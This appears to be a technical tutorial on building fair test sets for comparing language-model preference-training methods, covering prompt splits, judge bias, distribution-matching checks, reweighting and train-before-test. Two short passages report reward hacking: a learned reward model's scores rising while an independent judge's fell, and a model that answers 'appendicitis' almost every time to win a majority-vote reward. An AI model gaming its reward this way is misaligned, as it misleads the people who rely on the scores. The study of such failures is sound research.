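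Grouping pairs by prompt before splitting them is easy to skip, because a random split takes one line of code. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with 5,386 preference pairs but only 2,243 different prompts. If someone held out a random 10% of those pairs, a test pair whose prompt appears in three pairs would have a 99% chance of sharing that prompt with at least one training pair. The test set would then consist largely of training prompts with new responses.

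Groups can also be too broad. If the tax team put every question about pensions into one group and that group landed in the test set, the training prompts would include no pension questions, and the two sets would no longer match. A group should be just large enough to contain prompts that share an answer, an author or a template.

The validation set matters because each method has settings to tune. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes adjusting DPO's $\beta$ during training, ordinary DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 6.6% to 19.2% depending on $\beta$ alone. A team that tuned one method carefully and ran the other with default settings could mistake the effect of tuning for a difference between methods. Tuning on the test prompts would favour whichever method the team tried with more settings.

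The choice of baseline also matters, because if the baseline wins nearly every comparison, both methods score close to zero and the test can't separate them. *SLIME* (2026), another proposal for a preference-training method, reports that Arena-Hard's default baseline, OpenAI's o3-mini, was too strong for models with 4 billion parameters, and uses answers from Gemma 3 4B instead.

### Holding out prompts from the training source

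Sun and colleagues used held-out prompts in their comparison. They fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 100,000 example answers to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. They used another 120,000 prompts from the same dataset to build the preference data. The fine-tuned model generated several responses to each prompt, and a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, scored them. They labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random response as rejected.

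The researchers set aside 1,024 LMSYS prompts for tuning and another 1,024 for the final results. They also used the 805 AlpacaEval prompts as a test outside the training distribution. The same reward model judged every response, and the baseline was the model before preference training. The LMSYS test is unusually clean because its prompts, criteria and judge all match the training data.

Several of the methods need a short explanation. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) resembles DPO but also uses how much better the preferred response scored. Online methods, unlike offline ones, have the model write new responses during training and score those. RLOO is an online reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others for the same prompt. These are the win rates, in percent:

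| Method | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| RPO, offline | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO, online | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| RLOO, online | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| RPO, online with a learned reward model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |

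DPO, SimPO and offline RPO came out close together, with KTO behind them. The online methods did well when Nemotron rated their responses during training. That is a large advantage, because Nemotron was also the judge in the evaluation, and the offline methods were trained on its ratings of only a fixed set of responses. When online RPO instead used a separate reward model trained on the preference pairs, it barely improved on the starting model at 70 billion parameters. With only the pairs to learn from, the online methods did worse than the offline ones, so the table doesn't establish that online methods learn more from the same preference data.

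The team trained each 8B model three times. On the LMSYS prompts, the 95% interval was plus or minus 3 points for KTO and 1.2 for DPO. This kind of variation comes from training, so a larger test set wouldn't reduce it, and a comparison based on one run of each method is less certain than you would expect from its number of test prompts. The 70B results come from single runs.

### What the noisy MT-Bench curve can tell us

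Sun and colleagues introduced their setup with a smaller experiment meant to show that popular benchmarks can miss improvements that show up on a matched test. They trained the 8B model with DPO on two sets of prompts, one from LMSYS and one synthetic. During training, the reward and the win rate on held-out LMSYS prompts rose steadily, but the MT-Bench score went up and down with no clear trend. They attribute the lack of a trend to the indirect link between the training data and the benchmark.

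The curves show that MT-Bench was of little use for this purpose, but not that its prompts were the reason. MT-Bench differs from the held-out test in at least three other ways. It has 80 questions instead of 1,024, its judge was Mistral Large 2 instead of Nemotron, and that judge scored answers from 1 to 10 instead of comparing each one with the starting model's.

The small size of the test set would have caused much of the trouble by itself. At a win rate of 70%, the standard error is about 5 points with 80 prompts, compared with 1.4 points with 1,024. With 80 LMSYS prompts and Nemotron as the judge, a rise from 50% to 70% would probably still be detectable, but the difference between the two training sets would not, since it was only 2.3 points on the validation prompts.

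The AlpacaEval columns in the table are a better test of the conclusion, because there the prompts changed and the judge did not. Ranking the 11 trained versions of each model by win rate on LMSYS and again on AlpacaEval gives a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 8B versions and 0.92 for the 70B ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the 70B versions, the gap that changes most is between SimPO and a version of offline RPO that uses four responses per prompt. SimPO leads by 2.5 points on LMSYS and trails by 4 on AlpacaEval. That change is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the scores as separate samples, which is not surprising for the largest change among 55 pairs.

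With the judge held fixed, changing the prompts altered the rankings only a little. This doesn't mean that prompt shift is harmless in general, because AlpacaEval is quite close to the training data here. The Tülu 3 team found that nearly half of AlpacaEval overlaps with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sun and colleagues used prompts from about a fifth of that dataset, so their models had probably trained on some of the AlpacaEval prompts.

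The paper's appendix has better evidence for its thesis than the MT-Bench curve. It compares the models trained on the two sets of prompts, with the same method and judge throughout:

| Training prompts | Win rate on LMSYS | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Average reward on LMSYS | Average reward on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.600 ± 0.006 |
| Synthetic | 67.3 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 1.1 | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

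The model trained on LMSYS prompts does better on LMSYS, and the one trained on synthetic prompts does better on AlpacaEval. Some of the intervals overlap, but the models clearly differ in win rate on LMSYS and in reward on AlpacaEval. Only the test prompts can explain this reversal. However, the comparison is between two training datasets, not two training methods, so it supports a warning about comparing datasets more directly than one about comparing methods.

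To find out what went wrong with MT-Bench, someone could score the MT-Bench answers with Nemotron and the answers to 80 of the LMSYS prompts with Mistral Large 2. If Nemotron's scores on the MT-Bench questions rose steadily during training, the judge was probably the cause. If Mistral's scores on the 80 LMSYS prompts also fluctuated, the MT-Bench questions were unlikely to be the cause.

### One judge for the labels and the scores

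Using the same reward model as labeller and judge removes a source of mismatch, but it also rewards the trained model for copying the judge's mistakes. Suppose Nemotron gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, whether or not the bullet points help. The preference data will then favour bullet points, both methods will learn to use them, and the method that learns this more thoroughly will win. The test will have correctly identified which method best learned the preferences in the data, but it won't have shown that people prefer that method's answers.

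Sun and colleagues saw something like this with the learned reward model. As online training continued, that model's scores kept rising while Nemotron's fell, a case of reward hacking. They could detect it only because they had Nemotron as a second judge. If a method exploited a flaw in Nemotron itself, the experiment would not reveal it, because their setup defines Nemotron's scores as the truth.

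This problem can arise even when the judge is not the model that produced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of the same small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

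Their measure compares the win rate a copy gets from its own teacher with its average over both judges in the pair. The score would be 25%, for example, if each copy won 62.5% of the time according to its own teacher and 37.5% according to the other copy's teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the small model and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences.

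The training prompts were identical in every case, so matching the prompts can't remove this bias. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and we can't tell from the score which of two disagreeing judges is right. But the effect is larger than most gaps between preference-training methods. A team that labels its data with one model should repeat at least part of the test with an unrelated judge, and preferably have people check a sample. If the ranking holds, the shared judge's biases are unlikely to explain it.

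### Writing new prompts for the same domain

Sometimes a team cannot hold out prompts for the test set because the dataset is too small to spare many or because the team has already trained on all of it. The team can then ask the people who wrote the training prompts to write more.

Sencar and colleagues built a matching test set for a dataset meant to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Three teams of experts spent about a year collecting the preference pairs and 2,546 different prompts with good answers for supervised fine-tuning. The leader of each team then wrote 50 new prompts for the test, 150 in all.

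The researchers trained three versions of Gemma 3 4B. The baseline used only a large general dataset. The second (SFT-only) added the experts' example answers, and the third (SFT+DPO) added their preference pairs as well. All three versions went through DPO on the general preference data. The three team leaders then compared the models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They could declare a tie or reject both answers.

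SFT-only won 51.3% of judgments against the baseline's 14.4%, a difference far beyond chance. SFT+DPO won 28.0% against SFT-only's 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 150 prompts were plenty to detect the 37-point lead, but too few to show whether the 7-point lead was real.

The new prompts covered the same domain as the old ones but in different proportions. Team 1 had written about half of the training prompts for supervised fine-tuning but only a third of the test. This matters because the results varied widely from team to team:

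| Prompts | Share of training prompts | Lead of SFT-only over baseline | Lead of SFT+DPO over SFT-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 50.9% | +73.3 | +0.7 |
| Team 2 | 32.9% | +12.6 | +7.4 |
| Team 3 | 16.2% | +24.7 | +13.4 |
| Equal shares, as tested | – | +36.9 | +7.1 |
| Training shares | – | +45.5 | +5.0 |

The last row weights each team's result by its share of the training prompts. With this weighting, the benefit of the example answers looks larger and the benefit of the preference pairs smaller. Asking each team for the same number of test prompts doesn't reproduce the training mix.

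The experts also chose the two sets of prompts differently. A question entered the training data only if at least one of the models they were probing gave an unacceptable answer. The test questions didn't have to meet this condition, so they probably included more that the baseline could already handle. The test set therefore matches the training prompts less closely, but is a better guide to how the models handle ordinary questions on these subjects.

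When the compared models are trained on partly different data, the test prompts should match the part that differs. Sencar and colleagues sensibly did this. The experts' preference pairs made up less than 3% of all the pairs used for DPO, so a sample of the whole training mix would have contained hardly any prompts like theirs and would have diluted the effect too much to detect. When two methods train on exactly the same data, the test should match the whole training mix.

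Because the team leaders judged the answers, the test used the same criteria as the training data. Even so, the leaders agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 overall and only 0.04 for SFT+DPO against SFT-only. All three leaned the same way in each comparison, but one leader's verdict on a single prompt was little help in predicting another's. Even a test whose prompts match the training prompts perfectly can be weak if the criteria leave this much room for disagreement.

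Length may also have affected the comparison with the baseline, whose answers averaged 152 words, compared with 340 for SFT-only. Longer answers won more often. The experts wanted fuller explanations, so some of that preference is legitimate, but we can't tell from the study how much. Length is less of a concern when comparing SFT+DPO with SFT-only, because their answers had almost the same average length.

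### Matching the prompts of actual users

Several well-known benchmarks aim to resemble what people ask chatbots. AlpacaFarm's test set, for example, imitates requests to a public demo, while its training prompts come from the Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions. Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of these into separate parts for supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs, PPO's unlabelled prompts and validation, and set aside the other 10,000 for future use. They could have drawn a matched test set from those 10,000. The imitation of the demo was the better choice for their purpose, because they wanted to know which methods would work well for users.

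BenchBuilder, the software behind Arena-Hard, starts from real requests but selects heavily among them. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe the steps:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations of several turns and languages other than English.
2. They sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics using embeddings.
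3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy.
4. They dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics with an average below 5, which left a little over 500 topics.
5. They picked 250 of those topics at random and took two prompts from each.

The resulting test set contains hard, mostly technical problems, so it resembles Arena visitors' more demanding requests. It also gives a topic with thousands of requests no more weight than one with a few dozen. The researchers acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

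BenchBuilder selects hard prompts because they are better at telling models apart. When it was applied to another collection of conversations, WildChat, the 250 prompts it selected separated 86.7% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 75.6% for 250 random WildChat prompts. Agreement with human rankings, counting only confident verdicts, was 88.6% for the selected prompts and 36.4% for the random ones. Many prompts in a representative sample are requests that every model handles well, but removing them means that a 5-point lead on Arena-Hard no longer estimates the lead an average user would notice.

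Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to keep more of the natural mix in *WildBench*. They also began with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and kept only the last conversation from each device so that no single user could dominate. They then dropped any request with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another, and any that three strong models all rated as easy. They sampled 1,500 tasks from the rest so that the shares of categories such as coding and creative writing resembled WildChat's. Human reviewers reduced these to 1,024.

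Lin and colleagues count coding and debugging as more than 57% of Arena-Hard, while coding makes up only 6% of AlpacaEval. Their benchmark, WildBench, is more balanced than either and includes conversations of up to five turns. It leaves out easy, toxic and non-English requests, so it matches real use by category but not by difficulty. They also arranged with the WildChat team to keep their test conversations out of the public dataset, which keeps models from being trained on them by accident.

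Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) both train on UltraFeedback prompts and test on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Neither uses WildBench as a main benchmark. According to its paper, WildBench was last revised in May 2024, and people's requests to chatbots have surely changed since then.

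Arena-Hard and WildBench both report high correlations with the votes of Chatbot Arena users but, as with AlpacaFarm, these correlations reveal little about how well a benchmark separates similar models. Across 20 leading models, MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but it could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, though its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.93.

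A benchmark can use questions from real people and still not match the training prompts. Arena-Hard, for example, is close to a matched test for a model trained on Chatbot Arena logs, but it is a transfer test for a model trained on Reddit summaries. A company that collects preferences on its own users' requests can build a test set that matches both its training prompts and its users' requests as a whole, if it samples requests for training and testing in the same way. If it collects preferences only on requests where users complained, a test set that matches the training prompts will no longer match users' requests as a whole.

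### Checking the match with nearest neighbours

A team can check whether a new test set resembles the training prompts by turning every prompt into an embedding and looking for the closest training prompt to each test prompt. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of prompt $x$ and $\mu$ the average embedding of the training prompts. The check first subtracts the average and scales the result to length 1:

$$\tilde e(x) = \frac{e(x) - \mu}{\lVert e(x) - \mu \rVert}$$

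The similarity of a test prompt to its nearest neighbour in the training set $T$ is then

$$s(x) = \max_{x' \in T,\; x' \neq x}\; \tilde e(x)\cdot \tilde e(x')$$

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The condition $x' \neq x$ excludes $x$ from the search, so the same formula also works when $x$ is a training prompt.

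Subtracting the average matters because many embedding models place all texts in roughly the same direction. Take two prompts with the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical, but only because of the large first number, which all the texts share. Subtracting an average embedding of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

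Sencar and colleagues ran this check on their 150 new test prompts. After centring, random pairs of training prompts had a median similarity of about 0. The median similarity to the nearest training prompt was 0.45 for test prompts, compared with 0.50 between each training prompt and its nearest neighbour in the training set, so the test prompts were only slightly further away. None was an exact copy of a training prompt. The researchers read the test prompts and judged that six closely rephrased a training prompt. They calculated that removing those six could lower a model's win rate by at most 2 points.

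The 0.45 is meaningful mainly in comparison with the 0.50, because both numbers depend on the embedding model and the size of the training set. A larger set leaves less distance to the nearest prompt. Repetition in the training data distorts the comparison. Team 2's training prompts had a median similarity of 0.72 to each other because the team had often asked the same question in several ways. Its test prompts scored 0.48, which is in line with the other teams' but looks like a poor match beside 0.72. Grouping related prompts first, and searching for each prompt's nearest neighbor only outside its own group, would have avoided this.

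The check can also miss a real mismatch, as it did for Team 3. The median was 0.47 for both the team's test prompts and its training prompts, but only 18 of its 50 test prompts had a majority of Team 3 prompts among their ten nearest training prompts. Most of the other 32 were closer to Team 2's prompts. Team 3's leader had written questions well within the subject matter of the whole dataset but outside the part the team had been working on.

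Each test prompt needs only one close neighbour among the training prompts to score well. If all 150 questions had been about fasting, they could have scored very well while leaving most of the training subjects untested. Comparing the share of prompts in each subject between the two sets would catch this. It also helps to find the nearest test prompt to each training prompt and compare the result with that for a random sample, the same size as the test set, held out from the training data.

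Embeddings mainly capture meaning, so they may not reflect a change in format, such as an added system prompt or a list of tools. They also don't show how difficult a question is, or whether someone selected the training prompts because models had failed on them.

### Checking the match with a classifier

Another approach is to train a small classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the training set or the test set. If it can't do better than chance on prompts it hasn't seen, the sets are hard to tell apart.

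The team takes equal numbers of prompts from both sets and labels them $z = 0$ for training and $z = 1$ for test. It fits the classifier $c$ on part of this collection and measures its accuracy on the remaining $m$ prompts:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i) = z_i\big]$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. For $m = 400$ prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points, so an accuracy above 55% is good evidence of a difference. The team again has to keep related prompts together when splitting the collection, or the classifier could label a prompt correctly because it memorized a related one.

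The best accuracy that any classifier could reach depends on how much the two distributions differ:

$$a^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P(x) - Q(x)\big|$$

$P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of prompt $x$ in the training and test distributions. TV, the total variation distance, is the fraction of prompts that would have to change for one distribution to become the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no prompts.

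The classifier's accuracy is related to the size of the error in a comparison. In the earlier example of advice and code, the total variation distance between the training and test mixes is 0.6, and a classifier that recognised the subject would be right 80% of the time. Multiplying 0.6 by the 14-point range of method A's advantage gives 8.4 points, which is the change from A's lead of 7.2 to its deficit of 1.2.

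Even a crude rule can reveal a large mismatch between two sets of prompts. If 57% of Arena-Hard prompts and 6% of AlpacaEval prompts ask for code, guessing "Arena-Hard" for every coding prompt and "AlpacaEval" for the rest would be right about 75% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

A test set can still be suitable when the classifier's accuracy is high. The classifier may be relying on a full stop at the end of every test prompt, or on a different year in the newer prompts, and these differences may not affect the methods being compared. The team should read the prompts that the classifier labels with the most confidence. If the team can identify the difference, it can often remove that difference from the prompts. Otherwise, it can report the set as a transfer test.

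Low accuracy is weak evidence of a match if the classifier is poor or has few examples to learn from. With 150 test prompts, as in Sencar and colleagues' study, a team might fit the classifier on 200 prompts and test it on 100. The standard error would then be 5 points, so an accuracy of 58% could not be distinguished from chance. A classifier that uses embeddings will also miss differences in format that the embeddings don't capture. One that counts words and punctuation is more likely to detect a new template but may miss a change of subject expressed in ordinary vocabulary. Running both classifiers takes little extra work.

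It helps to try the checks first on a random sample of groups held out from the training data, which should pass, and on a set known to differ from that data, which should fail. Neither check can replace the search for copies, because a test set made up entirely of training prompts would pass both. Its nearest-neighbour similarity would be 1, and the classifier would do no better than guessing.

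## Correcting a comparison when the prompts cannot be matched

A team may notice a mismatch only after testing, or may have to use a benchmark that someone else chose. It can still try to correct the comparison by weighting the test prompts differently, or by training the models further and retesting them. Both corrections depend on assumptions that the test results alone can't confirm.

### Reweighting the test prompts

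If a test has too few code prompts, the simplest remedy is to count each one more heavily. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in the distribution of the available test prompts, and $q(x)$ its probability in the target distribution, the one the claim is about. (This is the usual notation for reweighting. In the earlier formula for the effect of the mix, $p_d$ was a share of the training prompts and $q_d$ a share of the test prompts.) Each prompt gets the weight

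$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

and the corrected advantage of method A over method B is

$$\hat G_q = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,(a_i - b_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if A's response to prompt $x_i$ beats the baseline and 0 if it doesn't, and $b_i$ is defined the same way for B.

In the earlier case, A leads by 10 points on advice and trails by 4 on code. Suppose the test has 400 advice prompts and 100 code prompts, but the company's users send 20% advice and 80% code. Each advice prompt then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each code prompt gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, A's lead of 7.2 points becomes a deficit of 1.2, as it would on a test with the users' mix.

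The correction costs precision, because the result now depends mostly on the 100 code prompts. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The weights add up to 500 and their squares to 1,625, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 250,000/1,625, or about 154. This formula assumes that $a_i - b_i$ varies about equally in every domain. With a correlation of 0.5 between A's and B's scores, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.2 points to 4.0. The 95% confidence interval then runs from A trailing by 9 points to A leading by 7, so the team can't tell which method is better for its users.

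Adding prompts helps little unless they come from the neglected domain. Another 300 advice prompts would raise the effective sample size from 154 to 155, while another 300 code prompts would raise it to 588. If the team can write or collect new prompts, a few hundred in the neglected domain would improve the comparison more than any reweighting.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size much less when the mismatch is milder. For example, reweighting Sencar and colleagues' 150 test prompts to match the three teams' training shares lowers it to 127.

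When the domains are hard to define, the classifier that checks whether two sets of prompts match can also supply the weights. Suppose it learned from equal numbers of target prompts and available test prompts, and let $c(x)$ be its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the target set. Then

$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

The classifier's probabilities now have to be accurate, which is harder than predicting the right label. A prompt with $c(x) = 0.98$ gets a weight of 49 and one with 0.99 gets 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. Weights this large can also make a test result too noisy to be useful. If one of 500 prompts has a weight of 99 and the rest have weights of 1, the effective sample size is about 35. Capping the large weight at 10 would raise it to about 430, but the result would then apply to a mix of prompts between the original and the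 target.

Reweighting corrects only each domain's share of the test prompts. It can't fix differences between the test's code prompts and users' code prompts. If the judge is biased on code questions, giving code more weight increases the effect of that bias on the overall result.

### Why no weight can supply a missing domain

Reweighting can't make up for a domain that the test leaves out, such as medical questions. For prompts in that domain, $p(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined, and the test has no results to reweight.

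The team can at least calculate how much the gap in the data could matter. Suppose the data has no medical questions, which make up 10% of the target, and A leads by 5 points on the other 90% after reweighting. That 90% contributes 4.5 points to A's overall lead. A's lead on medical questions could in principle be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so its overall lead is between −5.5 and +14.5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

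Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing domain. If the team assumes that neither method leads by more than 15 points on medical questions, A's overall lead is between 3 and 6 points. Readers who doubt that assumption can substitute their own. Dropping the medical questions and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 would hide the problem, because doing so amounts to assuming that A also leads by 5 points on medical questions.

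A missing format causes the same difficulty. No weighting of chat prompts can show how two models behave when they have tools.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to keep the test unchanged and fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, where they studied models whose developers had prepared them for a benchmark's task to different degrees, for example by including question-and-answer data in pretraining. Such preparation differs from leakage, because a model can be trained on multiple-choice questions that are not in the test. Later work calls fine-tuning all the models first *train-before-test*.

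One study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models for three epochs, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared on both tests. Fine-tuning changed a model's MMLU ranking by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

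Part of the newer models' original advantage came from the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability. When they listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Fine-tuning every model on multiple-choice questions removed these leads too.

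The fine-tuning examples have to suit the test. Most of them had four options per question, while MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten. On that test, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the team removed six wrong options from each question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and it was no longer significant.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether different benchmarks agree on how to rank models when all the models are equally prepared. They took 61 models from six families, with at most 14 billion parameters each, and 24 benchmarks that come with training data. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models, and chose the learning rate and checkpoint using validation data.

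They then compared the rankings from every pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau. The average tau rose from 0.52 without preparation to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. This means the average share of model pairs that swapped order between two benchmarks fell from about 24% to 12%.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different sizes, though. Almost any fair test will rank a 14-billion-parameter model above one with 70 million. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so about 36% of pairs still swapped after preparation. Researchers comparing training methods normally use copies of a single model, so these lower figures are more relevant to them than the 0.76.

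### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks don't come with training data, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

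Their alternative uses the test questions themselves, without the answers. It has two steps, both with GRPO:

1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the task's format.
2. The model writes 32 responses to each test question. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and responses that agree with it earn a reward.

After this preparation, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On GSM8K the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times when the preparation used supervised fine-tuning.

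Training on the test questions would normally count as leakage, so Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by preparing models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so memorising particular questions probably explains little of the improvement.

The first step is essential on some tasks. In a test of clinical diagnosis, a model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. The researchers also consider the method unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between responses is a poor sign of correctness. The method would be hard to use for most preference data, because two good replies to a request for advice are rarely similar enough to count as votes for the same answer.

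### Whether equal preparation suits comparisons of training methods

Preparing models equally removes differences in their earlier training. This is useful for comparing base models, but a researcher comparing DPO with PPO wants to measure those differences.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' own check of their method shows the danger. They gave some of the older models an epoch of training on the task data and left other copies alone. They then applied the full preparation to both groups. The table gives the size of the gap in points, alongside the gap between newer and older models:

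| Comparison | Test | Gap before preparation | Gap after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

In the last two rows, the gap came entirely from a training difference the researchers had introduced, and preparation erased it. This was a success for their purpose. But if the two groups had been models trained with methods A and B, the same procedure would have produced a tie even though one method had worked much better.

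Their analysis also assumes that further training on the task eventually stops helping. Suppose training on the task closes 90% of the distance between a model's score and a ceiling of 80%. A model at 70% rises to 79%, and one at 60% rises to 78%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 1 point whether it came from familiarity with the format, a better preference-training method or a larger set of preferences.

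Wang and Heckel's main result is open to the same objection. They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points before preparation, but the lead almost disappeared afterward. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. However, their preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which several of the other teams had also used to train their models. The result therefore shows that the base model could catch up with more training, but the earlier training may still have taught the other models something about reasoning.

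The 27-point figure is also uncertain, because the scores before preparation came from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after it themselves. In a similar comparison based on Llama 3.2 3B, the fine-tuned model scored 50.0% on MATH500 in the original paper and 46.3% after preparation, while the base model went from 0.6% to 40.5%. A difference in test settings could explain some of that change. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead even after preparation.

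A team that still wants to prepare its models can, as a check, prepare the starting model in the same way as the models trained with A and B. If all three then score about the same, the preparation has overwhelmed the effect of preference training, and a tie between A and B is uninformative. If both trained models still clearly beat the starting model, any remaining gap between them is more believable, although preparation may have changed its size.

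It is usually safer to teach the test's format before the preference training. The team can teach it to the shared starting model, train copies of that model with A and B, and test them without further training. Any difference in how well the methods teach the preferences is then still present at the test. This requires running the preference training again, and the result applies only to models prepared in that way. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, whether DPO or GRPO did better on news articles depended on the fine-tuning that came before. Adding pseudo-labelled data for the target domain has a similar drawback, because it replaces the models under comparison with different ones.

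Giving each model the same training before comparing them makes most sense when the question is which model to start from. For example, a company choosing an open model to train on its own preferences could reasonably give each candidate the same sample of that training and compare the results.

### Weighting benchmark questions to predict a preference

The weights $q(x)/p(x)$ depend only on where the prompts come from. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) instead learn a weight for each question from how well it predicts which models a judge prefers. They call this *benchmark alignment*.

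Let $x_{i,m}$ be model $i$'s score on question $m$, and $v_m$ the weight of that question. The model's total is $s_i = \sum_m v_m x_{i,m}$. For every pair in which the judge prefers model $i$ to model $j$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

This is the loss function of a reward model, with whole models in place of responses. Training raises the weight of questions that preferred models tend to get right and lowers the weight of those they tend to get wrong.

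The data came from a public leaderboard with results for thousands of models. Gutierrez and colleagues used about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. To get the preferences, they had the reward models ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA score each model's responses to IFEval, a sixth benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions. They learned the weights from smaller models and then tried to predict the order of pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would give 50.

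| Scoring | Helpfulness, ArmoRM | Helpfulness, GPT2 | Honesty, ArmoRM | Honesty, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equal | 54.2 | 48.0 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Best single task | 67.5 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| Learned weights | 77.8 | 62.0 | 77.4 | 74.6 |

With ArmoRM judging helpfulness, the learned weights raised accuracy from barely better than guessing to 77.8%. Using a single task, the one out of 52 whose ranking best matched the judge's, achieved more than half of that improvement. With GPT2 as the judge, the single task did as well as the learned weights. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that alignment works only when a benchmark already has some positive relation to the target preference.

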